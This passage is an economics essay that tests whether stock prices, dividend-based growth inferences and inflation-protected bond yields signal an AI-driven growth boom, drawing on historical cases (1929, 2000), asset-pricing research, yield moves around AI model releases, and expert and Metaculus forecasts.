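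The table's prices and dividends for 1929, 2000 and the years after each come from Robert Shiller's monthly record of the S&P 500 and its predecessors. DataHub republishes this record, with dividends up to mid-2023. The May 2026 yield is the one Wachter and Wachter use. The discount rate is 7 percent because *Stock Prices and Fundamentals* (Heaton and Lucas, 2000) reports an average real return of 7.3 percent on US shares between 1871 and 1998. All growth rates and returns are yearly averages after consumer price inflation.

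| | September 1929 | March 2000 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.06% |
| Implied growth at a 7% discount rate | 4.0% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Dividend growth over the next ten years | −2.4% | 1.0% | Not yet known |
| Dividend growth over a longer period | 0.3% (1929–1959) | 4.1% (2000–2022) | Not yet known |
| Return over the next ten years | About −2% | About −3% | Not yet known |

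Dividends fell by about 40 percent in the four years after 1929. In 1939 they were still 21 percent lower than in 1929, whereas growth of 4 percent a year would have left them 48 percent higher. They did not stay above their 1929 level until the 1950s.

The forecast of 2000 was more accurate. By 2010 dividends had risen only 10 percent, compared with the 76 percent implied by the forecast, but growth then picked up. Over the whole period to 2022, dividends grew much faster than the 1.4 percent a year that real earnings had grown over the previous century, according to Heaton and Lucas. Investors in 2000 were therefore right to expect faster growth, but they expected too much, and some of the growth came from buybacks. To earn 7 percent a year with dividends growing at 4.1 percent, they would have needed the index to trade at well over 100 times dividends by the end of 2022. It traded at less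 than 60 times, and they earned about 4 percent a year.

Wachter and Wachter's method would have given a higher boom probability in 2000 than it does now. TIPS yielded about 4 percent in March 2000. Adding a 5 percent equity premium and subtracting the dividend yield gives implied growth of 7.8 percent a year, and a boom probability of 4.6 percent a year if each boom multiplies dividends by 2.69. Growth of 7.8 percent a year would have raised dividends to more than five times their 2000 level by 2022, but they reached about 2.4 times that level.

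### Why the forecasts seemed reasonable

The best-known defender of 1929 prices was Irving Fisher, the Yale economist who said that shares had reached a "permanently high plateau". Barsky and De Long (1989), in *Bull and Bear Markets in the Twentieth Century*, summarise the case Fisher made that December, after the crash had begun. He argued that mergers had brought economies of scale, companies had started to apply research systematically, and managers had learned to run factories scientifically. He also cited more cooperative unions, the Federal Reserve's stabilisation of prices, and the productivity gains he expected from Prohibition.

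Barsky and De Long find the share prices of the late 1920s reasonable for someone who could not foresee the Depression. Real share prices had risen by 500 percent in the 1920s, but dividends had grown rapidly too, and the price-dividend ratio was only a bit higher than between 1900 and 1910. Investors did not have to believe in anything extraordinary to pay such prices. Prices then fell by 75 percent.

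McGrattan and Prescott (2004), in *The 1929 Stock Market*, go further and argue that shares were too cheap even at their peak. They estimated the value of companies' existing capital, including intangible capital such as know-how, and allowed for taxes on profits and dividends. They then compared the result with share prices, which required no forecast of dividends. This is evidence against a bubble, but it doesn't show that the growth forecast was right, because capital can be worth its price one year and stand idle a few years later when nobody is buying what it produces.

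Heaton and Lucas used the Gordon formula to infer expected growth from stock prices during the 1990s boom. Because companies can change their dividends at will, Heaton and Lucas assumed that half of all profits reach shareholders, which makes the adjusted price-dividend ratio twice the price-earnings ratio. This adjusted ratio was 48 in January 1998, compared with an average of 28 since 1872. At a required return of 7 percent, it implied permanent growth of 4.9 percent a year, and at 9 percent it implied 6.9 percent. If growth fell to 2 percent after ten years, earnings would have had to grow by 18.9 percent a year for those ten years to give investors a 9 percent return.

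They concluded that faster growth was unlikely to be the whole explanation and looked for reasons why investors might accept lower returns. The most promising was that mutual funds had made it easier to hold many different shares, which lowers risk. In their model, such changes could account for perhaps half of the rise in the ratio. They also write that growth of 2.4 percent and a required return of 6.6 percent would justify the prices of the time. This seems to be a mistake, because those numbers give a ratio of 24, which was the price-earnings ratio in January 1998 and half the adjusted price-dividend ratio.

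Their calculations show that the formula overstated growth even at ordinary prices, which is a problem for anyone using it to look for booms. At the average ratio of 28 and a required return of 7 percent, implied growth is 3.4 percent, 2 points more than earnings actually grew. With Wachter and Wachter's 8 percent discount rate, the average price between 1872 and 1998 would imply growth of 4.4 percent, or a boom probability of 2.6 percent a year if booms have to explain all of it.

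A fairer measure is how much more growth a price implies than an ordinary price would at the same discount rate. In January 1998 this excess was 1.5 percentage points. The S&P 500 traded at nearly 29 times earnings in early 2026, so its adjusted ratio was about 58, the same as in January 1999. That gives an excess of about 1.8 percentage points, which a boom probability of 1.1 percent a year would explain. This approach assumes that ordinary prices contained no expectation of booms, which may be wrong for a period that included electrification and the computer. But unlike the original calculation, it cancels any constant error in the discount rate.

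### Investors who extrapolate

Implied growth might be a poor forecast because investors base their expectations mostly on past growth. Barsky and De Long (1992), in *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?*, tested whether this could explain the long swings in US share prices. Over twenty-year periods between 1880 and 1991, a 1 percent larger rise in dividends was associated with a 1.6 percent larger rise in prices. The price-dividend ratio therefore tended to be high when dividends had already grown quickly.

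If dividends grow by an extra half a percentage point a year for twenty years, they end up about 10 percent higher, and the price-dividend ratio rises by about 6 percent. In the Gordon formula, with a gap of 4 percentage points between the discount rate and the growth rate, that rise implies an increase of about 0.24 points in expected growth. Investors therefore behaved as if about half of any change in growth over the past twenty years would last forever.

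Barsky and De Long then modeled an investor who estimates growth by averaging all past dividend growth, with each year counting 3 percent less than the one after it. Growth from more than thirty years ago still makes up 40 percent of the estimate. With a constant discount rate of 6 percent, the prices this investor would pay explain 73 percent of the variation in actual twenty-year price changes.

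Nobody could have shown that an investor who believed long-run growth drifts slowly was wrong. In Barsky and De Long's simulations, growth did drift slowly, but the best estimate from 120 years of data was zero drift in 36 cases out of 100. If growth does not drift, though, investors have spent a century reacting to permanent changes in growth that did not happen.

The same rule explains only part of today's prices. Real dividends per share grew by nearly 7 percent a year between 2010 and 2022, starting from a level that the financial crisis had depressed. At the end of 2022, those twelve years would have counted for about 30 percent of the investor's estimate. If growth before 2010 averaged a little over 1 percent, the investor would have expected about 3 percent and paid about 33 times dividends. An investor who looked only at those twelve years would have expected nearly 7 percent, more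 than the 5.9 percent that the May 2026 price implies at a discount rate of 7 percent. Such an investor could therefore pay today's prices without having any opinion about AI.

### Does a high ratio predict growth or low returns?

A proper test of the formula has to use every year. People pick out 1929 and 2000 because prices crashed afterwards, which biases the comparison against the formula. Other booms ended differently. Share prices rose about fivefold in real terms between 1949 and 1969 while dividends doubled, and Barsky and De Long point out that an investor who sold in 1956 because prices looked high made a mistake.

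John Campbell and Robert Shiller worked out how to do this in the late 1980s. Their method starts from the definition of a return, as the St. Louis Fed's derivation of the Gordon formula does. Suppose shares are expensive compared with dividends. Then either dividends will grow faster than usual or shareholders will earn less than usual, unless the ratio keeps climbing for ever. In logarithms, this is approximately

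pd = constant + (Δd₁ − r₁) + ρ(Δd₂ − r₂) + ρ²(Δd₃ − r₃) + …

Here pd is the logarithm of today's price-dividend ratio, Δd₁ is dividend growth over the next year, r₁ is next year's return, and so on. The weight ρ is about 0.96, so later years count for less. The Campbell-Shiller version lets growth and returns vary from year to year, and the Gordon formula is the special case in which both are constant. The Campbell-Shiller version holds for actual growth and returns as well as for those investors expected.

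If the price-dividend ratio is 10 percent above average, faster dividend growth and lower returns must together account for the extra 10 percent. Economists can therefore measure how much has come from each. An analyst who holds the discount rate fixed when inferring growth from a high price assumes that all of it comes from faster growth.

John Cochrane's *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2008) found that high price-dividend ratios in US data for 1926 to 2004 predicted low returns rather than high dividend growth. When the ratio was 10 percent above average, the return over the next year was about 1 percentage point lower than usual. Dividend growth was also about 0.1 points lower, although it should have been higher if prices had reflected accurate growth forecasts. About 94 percent of any deviation from the average remained a year later, so low returns lasted a long time. Over all later years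 combined, returns accounted for about 109 percent of the variation in the ratio and dividend growth for about minus 9 percent.

The evidence that the dividend-price ratio predicts returns is statistically weak by itself. Cochrane simulated data in which returns were unpredictable, and about 22 percent of the simulations still showed a relationship at least as strong as the real one. The lack of predictable dividend growth is stronger evidence. If returns were unpredictable, the ratio could vary as it does only if it predicted dividend growth, and fewer than 2 percent of the simulations showed as little sign of this as the real data do.

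Campbell and Shiller reached a similar conclusion in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, using annual US data from 1871 to 2000 and quarterly data for twelve countries since 1970. They found that valuation ratios were useful mainly for forecasting changes in share prices, and forecast the growth of dividends, earnings and productivity poorly. The productivity result matters most here because the US data cover electrification, the car and the computer, and a high ratio still did little to predict faster productivity growth.

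Later work has found dividends to be more predictable. Long Chen found that the dividend yield predicted dividend growth before the Second World War but not afterwards, perhaps partly because managers began to smooth dividends. In Barsky and De Long's data, yearly dividend changes became almost half as variable after 1940, so dividends could take many years to reflect good news. Borja Larrain and Motohiro Yogo measured cash flow as all the cash that companies pay to shareholders and lenders, minus what they raise from them, and found that expected cash flow explained most of the movements in the value of companies.

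Jules van Binsbergen and Ralph Koijen (2010) treated expected growth and expected returns as hidden variables and estimated them from the whole history of prices and dividends. Their estimates explained 14 to 32 percent of the variation in yearly dividend growth and 8 to 9 percent of the variation in returns. Growth can be predictable even if the price-dividend ratio doesn't predict it, because expected growth and expected returns tend to rise together and their effects on the ratio largely cancel. This helps to explain Cochrane's result, but it weakens the Gordon inference, which relies on the ratio alone.

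None of this research can show what investors believed, because low returns after high prices could mean either that investors knowingly accepted lower returns or that they expected growth that never came. In the second case, the formula correctly measures the growth investors expected, but their expectations were wrong. Stock analysts' long-term forecasts give some support to the second explanation, since they have tended to be too optimistic after strong earnings growth. The formula is therefore more reliable for inferring what investors expect than for predicting what will happen.

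For the second purpose, the historical record suggests shrinking the estimate. If a third of the excess growth implied by the 2026 price arrives, which is a larger share than Cochrane's results support, the excess falls from 1.8 points to 0.6. The boom probability then falls from 1.1 percent a year to less than 0.4 percent.

The regressions may not apply to AI, because they measure what usually followed a high ratio, and a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be unusual. Investors might be right this time even though they were wrong about ordinary booms. But prices looked much the same before booms that fell short, so the case for a transformation has to rest on evidence about AI.

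### Rational booms that end in a crash

Pastor and Veronesi (2006) explained Nasdaq prices using convexity, the effect by which uncertainty about growth raises a share's price. They calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about technology companies' future profits to justify prices at the peak, and judged the answer high but plausible. The same uncertainty could explain why the shares were so volatile, because even minor news moves prices a lot when investors know little. Prices fell when the news turned bad, as Nasdaq companies' profitability dropped by a record amount in 2000 and 2001.

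Volatility gives forecasters a rough way to distinguish two explanations of a high share price. If investors are confident of steady fast growth, the price should be fairly stable, whereas a small chance of spectacular growth should make it react sharply to news. But investor moods can also make prices volatile, so this evidence isn't decisive.

Pastor and Veronesi's 2009 paper on technological revolutions instead attributes the crash to a rising discount rate. At first only a few small companies use a new technology. Their fortunes have little effect on anyone's total wealth, so investors can spread the risk and demand little extra return. If the technology keeps doing well, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt everybody at once, so investors demand a higher return. Good news raises both expected profits and the discount rate, and late in the revolution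 the discount rate can rise so quickly that prices fall while profits are still improving.

An analyst who used the Gordon formula with a fixed discount rate would interpret the fall in prices as a loss of confidence in the technology, at a time when investors were becoming more certain that everyone would adopt it.

Gutierrez and Ready reran the model with Pastor and Veronesi's own code and found that the crash depends on the simplifying assumption that the economy decides only once, on a date fixed in advance, whether to adopt the technology or reject it forever. Shortly before that date, a little good news can move the chance of adoption from low to high, which makes the discount rate jump and the price fall.

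In the more realistic version, companies can choose when to adopt the technology. Good news then brings the expected adoption date forward gradually, starting early in the revolution, so the discount rate also rises gradually. Higher expected profits always raise prices by more than the higher discount rate lowers them, so the average price rises until adoption. Gutierrez and Ready got the same result with 16 combinations of values for risk aversion, the cost of conversion and other inputs. They could produce a crash only with values they consider implausible, such as profitability that returns to normal extremely quickly.

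They also explain why this was easy to miss. For the realistic version, Pastor and Veronesi reported the ratio of market value to book value, which rises and then falls. The ratio falls because high profits quickly increase the companies' book value, even though their share prices keep rising.

Gutierrez and Ready then tested for the mechanism in real data. If the mechanism caused the dot-com crash, prices should have started to fall while profits were still rising. They tracked profits as a fraction of book value for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996. Both actual profits and analysts' forecasts for the coming year fell along with share prices, and they fell far more than at companies listed on the older exchanges.

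For AI, they used the companies held by the five largest AI-focused funds, from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together, and profitability rose much faster than at other companies. They argue that AI should already be in the dangerous stage, because about 70 percent of firms in a survey they cite were using it. Because prices had not fallen, they doubt that this mechanism will end the AI boom.

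The AI test is weaker than the dot-com one because nobody can measure the probability investors assign to the whole economy adopting AI, and the turning point could still be ahead. Shares of the large cloud companies fell in autumn 2026 while the companies were still highly profitable, which looks a little like the predicted pattern. But most of them had negative free cash flow, which gave investors another reason to sell.

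If Gutierrez and Ready are right, holding the discount rate fixed causes little error when comparing one month with the next. The error could still be large over a decade, because the discount rate rises throughout the revolution.

### Prices that finance the growth they assume

All of these tests treat the price as a forecast of growth that would happen anyway. But companies invest more when their shares are expensive, so the price can change the outcome, an effect the Gordon formula leaves out. *Stock Prices and Fundamentals in a Production Economy* (Kiley, 1999) compared the formula with an economy-wide model that includes production, and found that the effects of faster growth or a lower required return on share values differed between the two in kind as well as in size. When companies can build more capital, a high share price leads them to build new factories, and the added capacity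 lowers the return on each one.

Caballero (2026) uses this link in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* to argue that overpriced shares can leave the economy permanently richer. In the model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so building more of it shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. The owners save a larger part of their income as they get richer, which lowers interest rates and makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping.

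As a result, the economy can settle in a state with little AI capital and relatively high interest rates, or in one with a lot of AI capital and lower rates. It can stay in the second state without help. An economy that starts with little capital never crosses the threshold between the two if investors price shares correctly, because companies then don't invest enough.

Mistaken optimism can carry it across. Caballero supposes that investors believe AI capital will earn an extra return, x, which it does not in fact earn. They bid up the price of capital and companies build more. Meanwhile the evidence comes in and the belief fades, following

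x after t years = x₀/(1 + h₀t),

where x₀ is the initial belief and h₀ is how fast investors learn at the start. If x₀ is 3 percent and h₀ is 0.1, the belief takes ten years to halve. If h₀ is 0.5, it halves in two.

The optimism needed to sustain the boom shrinks as AI capital accumulates, and reaches zero at the threshold. If capital reaches the threshold before investors' optimism falls below the required level, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and continues to grow. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started. Above a certain speed of learning, this happens however optimistic investors are at first.

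Shareholders in the model do badly even when the boom succeeds, because they pay for a return that never comes and give up spending to finance the investment. Poor returns after 1929 and 2000 therefore do not prove that the investment was wasted. Caballero quotes Keynes, who thought the world had been enormously enriched by what it built between 1925 and 1929. However, real dividends fell in the decade after 1929 and barely grew in the decade after 2000, which is harder to reconcile with a successful transition in either case.

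Caballero uses the model as an illustration and does not fit it to data. Its account of failure is mild. Wages never fall below their starting level because the model has no unemployment or bank failures, both of which followed the 1929 crash. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, half of what a boom had built would be gone within two and a half years after companies stopped replacing it. Optimism would then have to last longer than it would for railways or fibre-optic cable, which lose value more slowly.

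During such a boom, investors who believe in an extra return of 2 percent accept a dividend yield 2 points lower than they otherwise would. An analyst who used the Gordon formula with the usual discount rate would misread those 2 points as expected dividend growth and add about 1.2 points to the yearly boom probability, although the investors were mistaken about returns and might not have expected faster growth.

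## Comparing the estimate with bond yields and forecasts

Forecasters cannot separate the growth investors expect from the return they demand using a share price alone, so they need evidence that does not depend on the equity premium. Inflation-protected government bonds are one source, because investors can value them without forecasting company profits. Surveys and forecasting sites are another, because participants state a date or probability directly.

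### The bond argument

Chow and colleagues find that the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction discourages saving and so raises long-term real interest rates. They find this in models with one representative household, models where people cannot insure against every risk, and models with overlapping generations. In January 2023, they concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within that period, and that markets might be wrong.

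The argument depends on a link between growth and interest rates, which earlier studies had struggled to find. Many of those studies used short-term rates, which can mislead because growth slows when a central bank raises them. Chow and colleagues used long-term rates, comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields came before faster growth. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence on its own. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, which leaves at most four 20-year periods, and those overlap almost completely.

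They therefore added the survey-based real rates described earlier, a larger sample covering 89 countries over about thirty years. They also examined how rates responded to bursts of patenting, which should change growth expectations but not be caused by interest rates. Both approaches supported the link, with an average estimate that an extra point of expected growth adds about half a point to the real rate. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 revision of the paper still finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

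### How much a yield can reveal

Even if the link is strong, a bond yield is an imprecise measure of probability. If transformative AI arrived in 20 years and raised growth from 2 to 30 percent a year for the following decade, people in 30 years would be about 11 times richer than otherwise. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending (a θ of 1 in the Ramsey rule), a dollar repaid then would be worth about an eleventh as much to them.

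Investors who were certain of this would pay very little for a 30-year bond. If they thought it merely possible, they would pay the weighted average of the bond's values with and without transformative AI. A 10 percent chance can therefore lower the price by at most 10 percent, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield over 30 years. The table assumes that the bond pays everything at the end and would yield 2 percent without AI.

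| Chance investors give to this scenario | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 10.6% |

Extinction in 20 years would give similar figures, because the bond would be worth nothing instead of an eleventh of its normal value.

The thirty-year TIPS yield of 3.19 percent on 23 November 2026 corresponds to a chance of about 32 percent that explosive growth begins by the 2050s. If the yield would have been 2.5 percent without AI, the chance falls to 20 percent, and if it would have been 3 percent, to about 6 percent. Nobody knows to within half a point what the yield would have been without AI. The yield is therefore good evidence that bond investors are not confident of explosive growth by the 2050s, but it can't distinguish a one-in-three chance from almost none.

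### Where yields stand

The 30-year real yield was 2.75 percent when Halperin recorded an interview for the Mercatus Center on 31 March 2026. He called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if markets shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco. He said growth of 10 or 30 percent a year would clearly push rates up, but growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect.

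Chow and colleagues' average estimate implies that real rates would rise by about 1.3 percentage points if growth rose from 2.5 to 5 percent. Halperin puts the rise in long-term rates since the worst of the pandemic at 3 to 4 points and thinks monetary policy probably caused it. A rise that large could easily hide a 1.3-point effect. His claim is therefore narrower than the one in the 2023 post. He thinks markets expect no explosive growth in the next five to ten years, and perhaps the next twenty, but he considers a boom like that of the late 1990s plausible and a much larger acceleration possible later.

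Yields have risen further since he spoke. An auction of 30-year TIPS on 20 August produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest since the Treasury resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year TIPS yield reached 2.95 percent on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). That is still well below the ten-year record of 4.41 percent, set in January 2000 near the peak of the dot-com boom (*US-Anleihen*).

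Under the table's assumptions, the rise in the 30-year yield from 2.75 to 3.19 percent would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from about 22 to 32 percent. But there are more ordinary explanations for the rise. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of around 6 percent of GDP. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. The AI companies' borrowing reflects their managers' hopes for profits from AI, but it doesn't show that savers expect to be rich.

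### Yields around AI model releases

A forecaster can avoid the problem of the unknown baseline by watching how yields change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks. If the bond argument is right, good news about AI should have raised yields.

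Because 16 of the 30 release dates are in 2025, the periods around neighbouring releases overlap, and a simple average would count some days more than once. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all the releases near it, then added up the changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. They repeated this with 30 days on each side.

They then checked whether chance could explain the result. In one test, they replaced the real dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test accounts for labs rushing out a model because a rival has just released one, but it could use only releases up to early July 2025.

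They also used Metaculus to divide the releases into signs of faster and slower progress. A release was a sign of faster progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around it, and of slower progress otherwise. The next table shows how often a result at least as extreme would occur if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many maturities at once.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
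|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 that signalled faster progress | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 that signalled faster progress | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 that signalled slower progress | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 13 that signalled slower progress | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward and absent for the other 13. This contrast alone does not prove that the two groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and how far yields moved. Over the 15-day windows, releases that brought the date forward more tended to lower yields more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The relationship was not significant over the 30-day windows.

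The timing is less convincing. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Some outsiders do see models early, and the testing organisation METR had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, but that kind of access better explains a fall starting one week before release than one starting three weeks before. The results also rest on few events. One of the dates is 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any single date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three removes the statistical significance.

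The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no matching response, moving around the releases roughly as they did around random dates. If a release lowered the TIPS yield by 0.1 percentage points and left the dividend yield unchanged, an analyst using the Gordon formula with a fixed equity premium would conclude that news of faster AI progress had lowered expected dividend growth by 0.1 percentage points.

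### Why good news might lower yields

The simplest model gives a similar answer. With a risk aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two would also fit. Changes in uncertainty about growth seem to explain very little.

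Added up over 30 releases, these effects are implausibly large, at 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. The thirty-year TIPS yield averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. If the releases had lowered it by 2.93 points, it would otherwise have been about 5.5 percent, higher than the ten-year TIPS yield has ever been. More likely, yields recover after the six weeks or the estimates are too high. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and the model's assumptions implausible, and consider three explanations in which growth expectations need not fall.

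Two of them rely on models from earlier sections. In Maresca's model, AI enriches owners of risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. In Caballero's, extra saving by the rich pushes interest rates down, which can happen even if most people spend more.

The third explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer, a possibility Wachter and Wachter also allow for. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that Treasury investors are therefore implicitly betting on productivity growth. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around most of the releases, and yields on corporate bonds fell too. Neither fact rules the explanation out, since AI could also make companies safer borrowers.

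An explanation should also account for Daniel Björkegren's finding, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, that yields fall when labs release models that only they can run but rise when labs publish a model's weights for anyone to use. That pattern would make sense if investors care about who captures the gains from AI as well as how large the gains are, and it fits Maresca's and Caballero's accounts better than it fits the simplest model.

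None of the three explains why yields fell after signs of faster progress but did not rise after signs of slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news on balance. Metaculus also has a forecast of whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases, and still rose by 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. Most of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95 percent since the autumn of 2023, leaving little room to rise.

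### Surveys and forecasting sites

Wachter and Wachter's boom probability of 4 percent a year is easier to compare with such forecasts over a longer period. The chance of at least one boom in 20 years is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 percent. Conversely, any forecast like "50 percent by 2047" can be converted to a constant yearly chance. The table shows three forecasts converted this way.

| Who is forecasting | Event | Forecast | Equivalent chance per year | Chance over 20 years at that rate |
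|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, through the Gordon formula | AI companies become 2.69 times as productive | 4% a year after 2030 | 4% | 56% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 2.9% | 44% |
| Economists surveyed before 2024 | Human-level machine intelligence | Median later than 2070 | Below 1.5% | Below 26% |
| Metaculus users | Human-level AI | Above 95% before 2040 | Above 17% | Above 97% |

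The economists' forecast comes from a survey by Korinek and others that Chow and colleagues cite. AI researchers in the same survey gave a median date before 2050, and the answers depended on how the question was worded. Experts' predicted dates have moved earlier. In surveys of machine-learning researchers published in 2018 and 2022, the median dates for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks were 2061 and 2059, compared with 2047 in the larger survey in the table.

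The share-price estimate is close to the AI researchers' forecast, but mostly by coincidence, because the two measure the chances of different events. Human-level AI could exist for years before companies reorganise around it, and regulators or a shortage of robots could slow its spread. A boom, meaning a 2.69-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity, could happen without human-level AI, and the first boom adds only about 5 percent to GDP. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI would need three more booms after the first to more than double GDP. If the chance of a boom is 4 percent a year, the chance of three or more in the 20 years after 2030 is about 4 percent. Including a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of 2029 and 2030 raises the chance of three more by 2050 to about 25 percent, but those 50 percent chances are an assumption and don't come from share prices.

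Few people directly forecast growth above 30 percent a year, the rate Chow and colleagues consider. Metaculus asks when world output will first grow that fast, but only 144 people had answered by June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for its question on general AI. In a 2023 survey of European economists by the Centre for Macroeconomics, 64 percent expected AI to raise global growth over the next decade to 4 to 6 percent, the range given in the survey, though many of them added that they expected a smaller increase. The other respondents expected no change.

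Bond yields are hard to reconcile with the Metaculus forecast unless investors think human-level AI would affect the economy slowly. If they were 95 percent sure of the scenario in the earlier table, with a decade of 30 percent growth starting in 20 years, the 30-year real yield would be about 9 percent. The actual yield is 3.19 percent, so investors must doubt that human-level AI is coming so soon or that it would bring anything like 30 percent growth. Halperin's remarks suggest a third possibility, that bond investors and people in the AI industry are both sincere and one group is wrong. He notes that people in the industry are staking tens of billions of dollars and their careers on another industrial revolution arriving soon.

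### How 7 percent growth fits with a 3 percent yield

Wachter and Wachter infer growth of 7 percent a year from share prices. If the whole economy were about to grow that fast, the Ramsey rule with a θ of 1 would imply a real interest rate above 7 percent, but the actual rate is 3.19 percent. The two figures are compatible mainly because share prices reflect expected growth in dividends, while the interest rate reflects expected growth in the whole economy.

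Dividends are a small enough part of the economy that they can grow quickly for decades without raising real bond yields much. At a yield of 1.06 percent, an index worth $58.4 trillion pays about $620 billion a year, or 2 percent of US output. If those dividends grew by 7 percent a year for 30 years while all other income grew by 2.5 percent, they would end up at 7 percent of output, and output would have grown by an average of just under 2.7 percent a year. Even with a θ of 2, the extra growth would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year real yield. After 60 years, dividends would be 22 percent of output and the economy would be growing by 3.5 percent a year.

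The bonds also mature before companies pay most of the dividends that share prices reflect. If investors expect AI to transform the economy in the 2060s, that need not affect the yield of a bond that matures in 2056.

The assumed equity premium may make the gap between the two readings look wider than it is. With November's figures, the TIPS yield minus the dividend yield is about 2.1 percent, and any implied growth above that comes from the premium. Normal growth is 2.5 percent, so if investors required only 0.4 points more from shares than from TIPS, the share price would imply no boom. Counting net buybacks of 1.5 percent as part of the yield raises that threshold to 1.9 points. Both thresholds are well below the 4 to 5 points in most of the estimates, so share prices probably do reflect some extra growth. But a forecaster who thinks the premium has shrunk to 3 points would infer much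 less extra growth, and would have little of the gap left to explain.

Maresca's model offers another way to combine fast growth with low bond yields. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity in the model, even if companies adopt it very quickly. But the model's high equity premium would make shares cheap, which makes the share price harder to explain.

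If AI's small share of the economy explains current bond yields, yields should rise as that share grows. If AI reached about a fifth of output and a boom still had a 4 percent chance each year, the possibility of a boom would add 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points to real interest rates under the Ramsey rule, depending on θ. If yields then stayed near 3 percent, that would suggest that investors no longer expected further booms, or that something like Maresca's or Caballero's mechanism was holding rates down.
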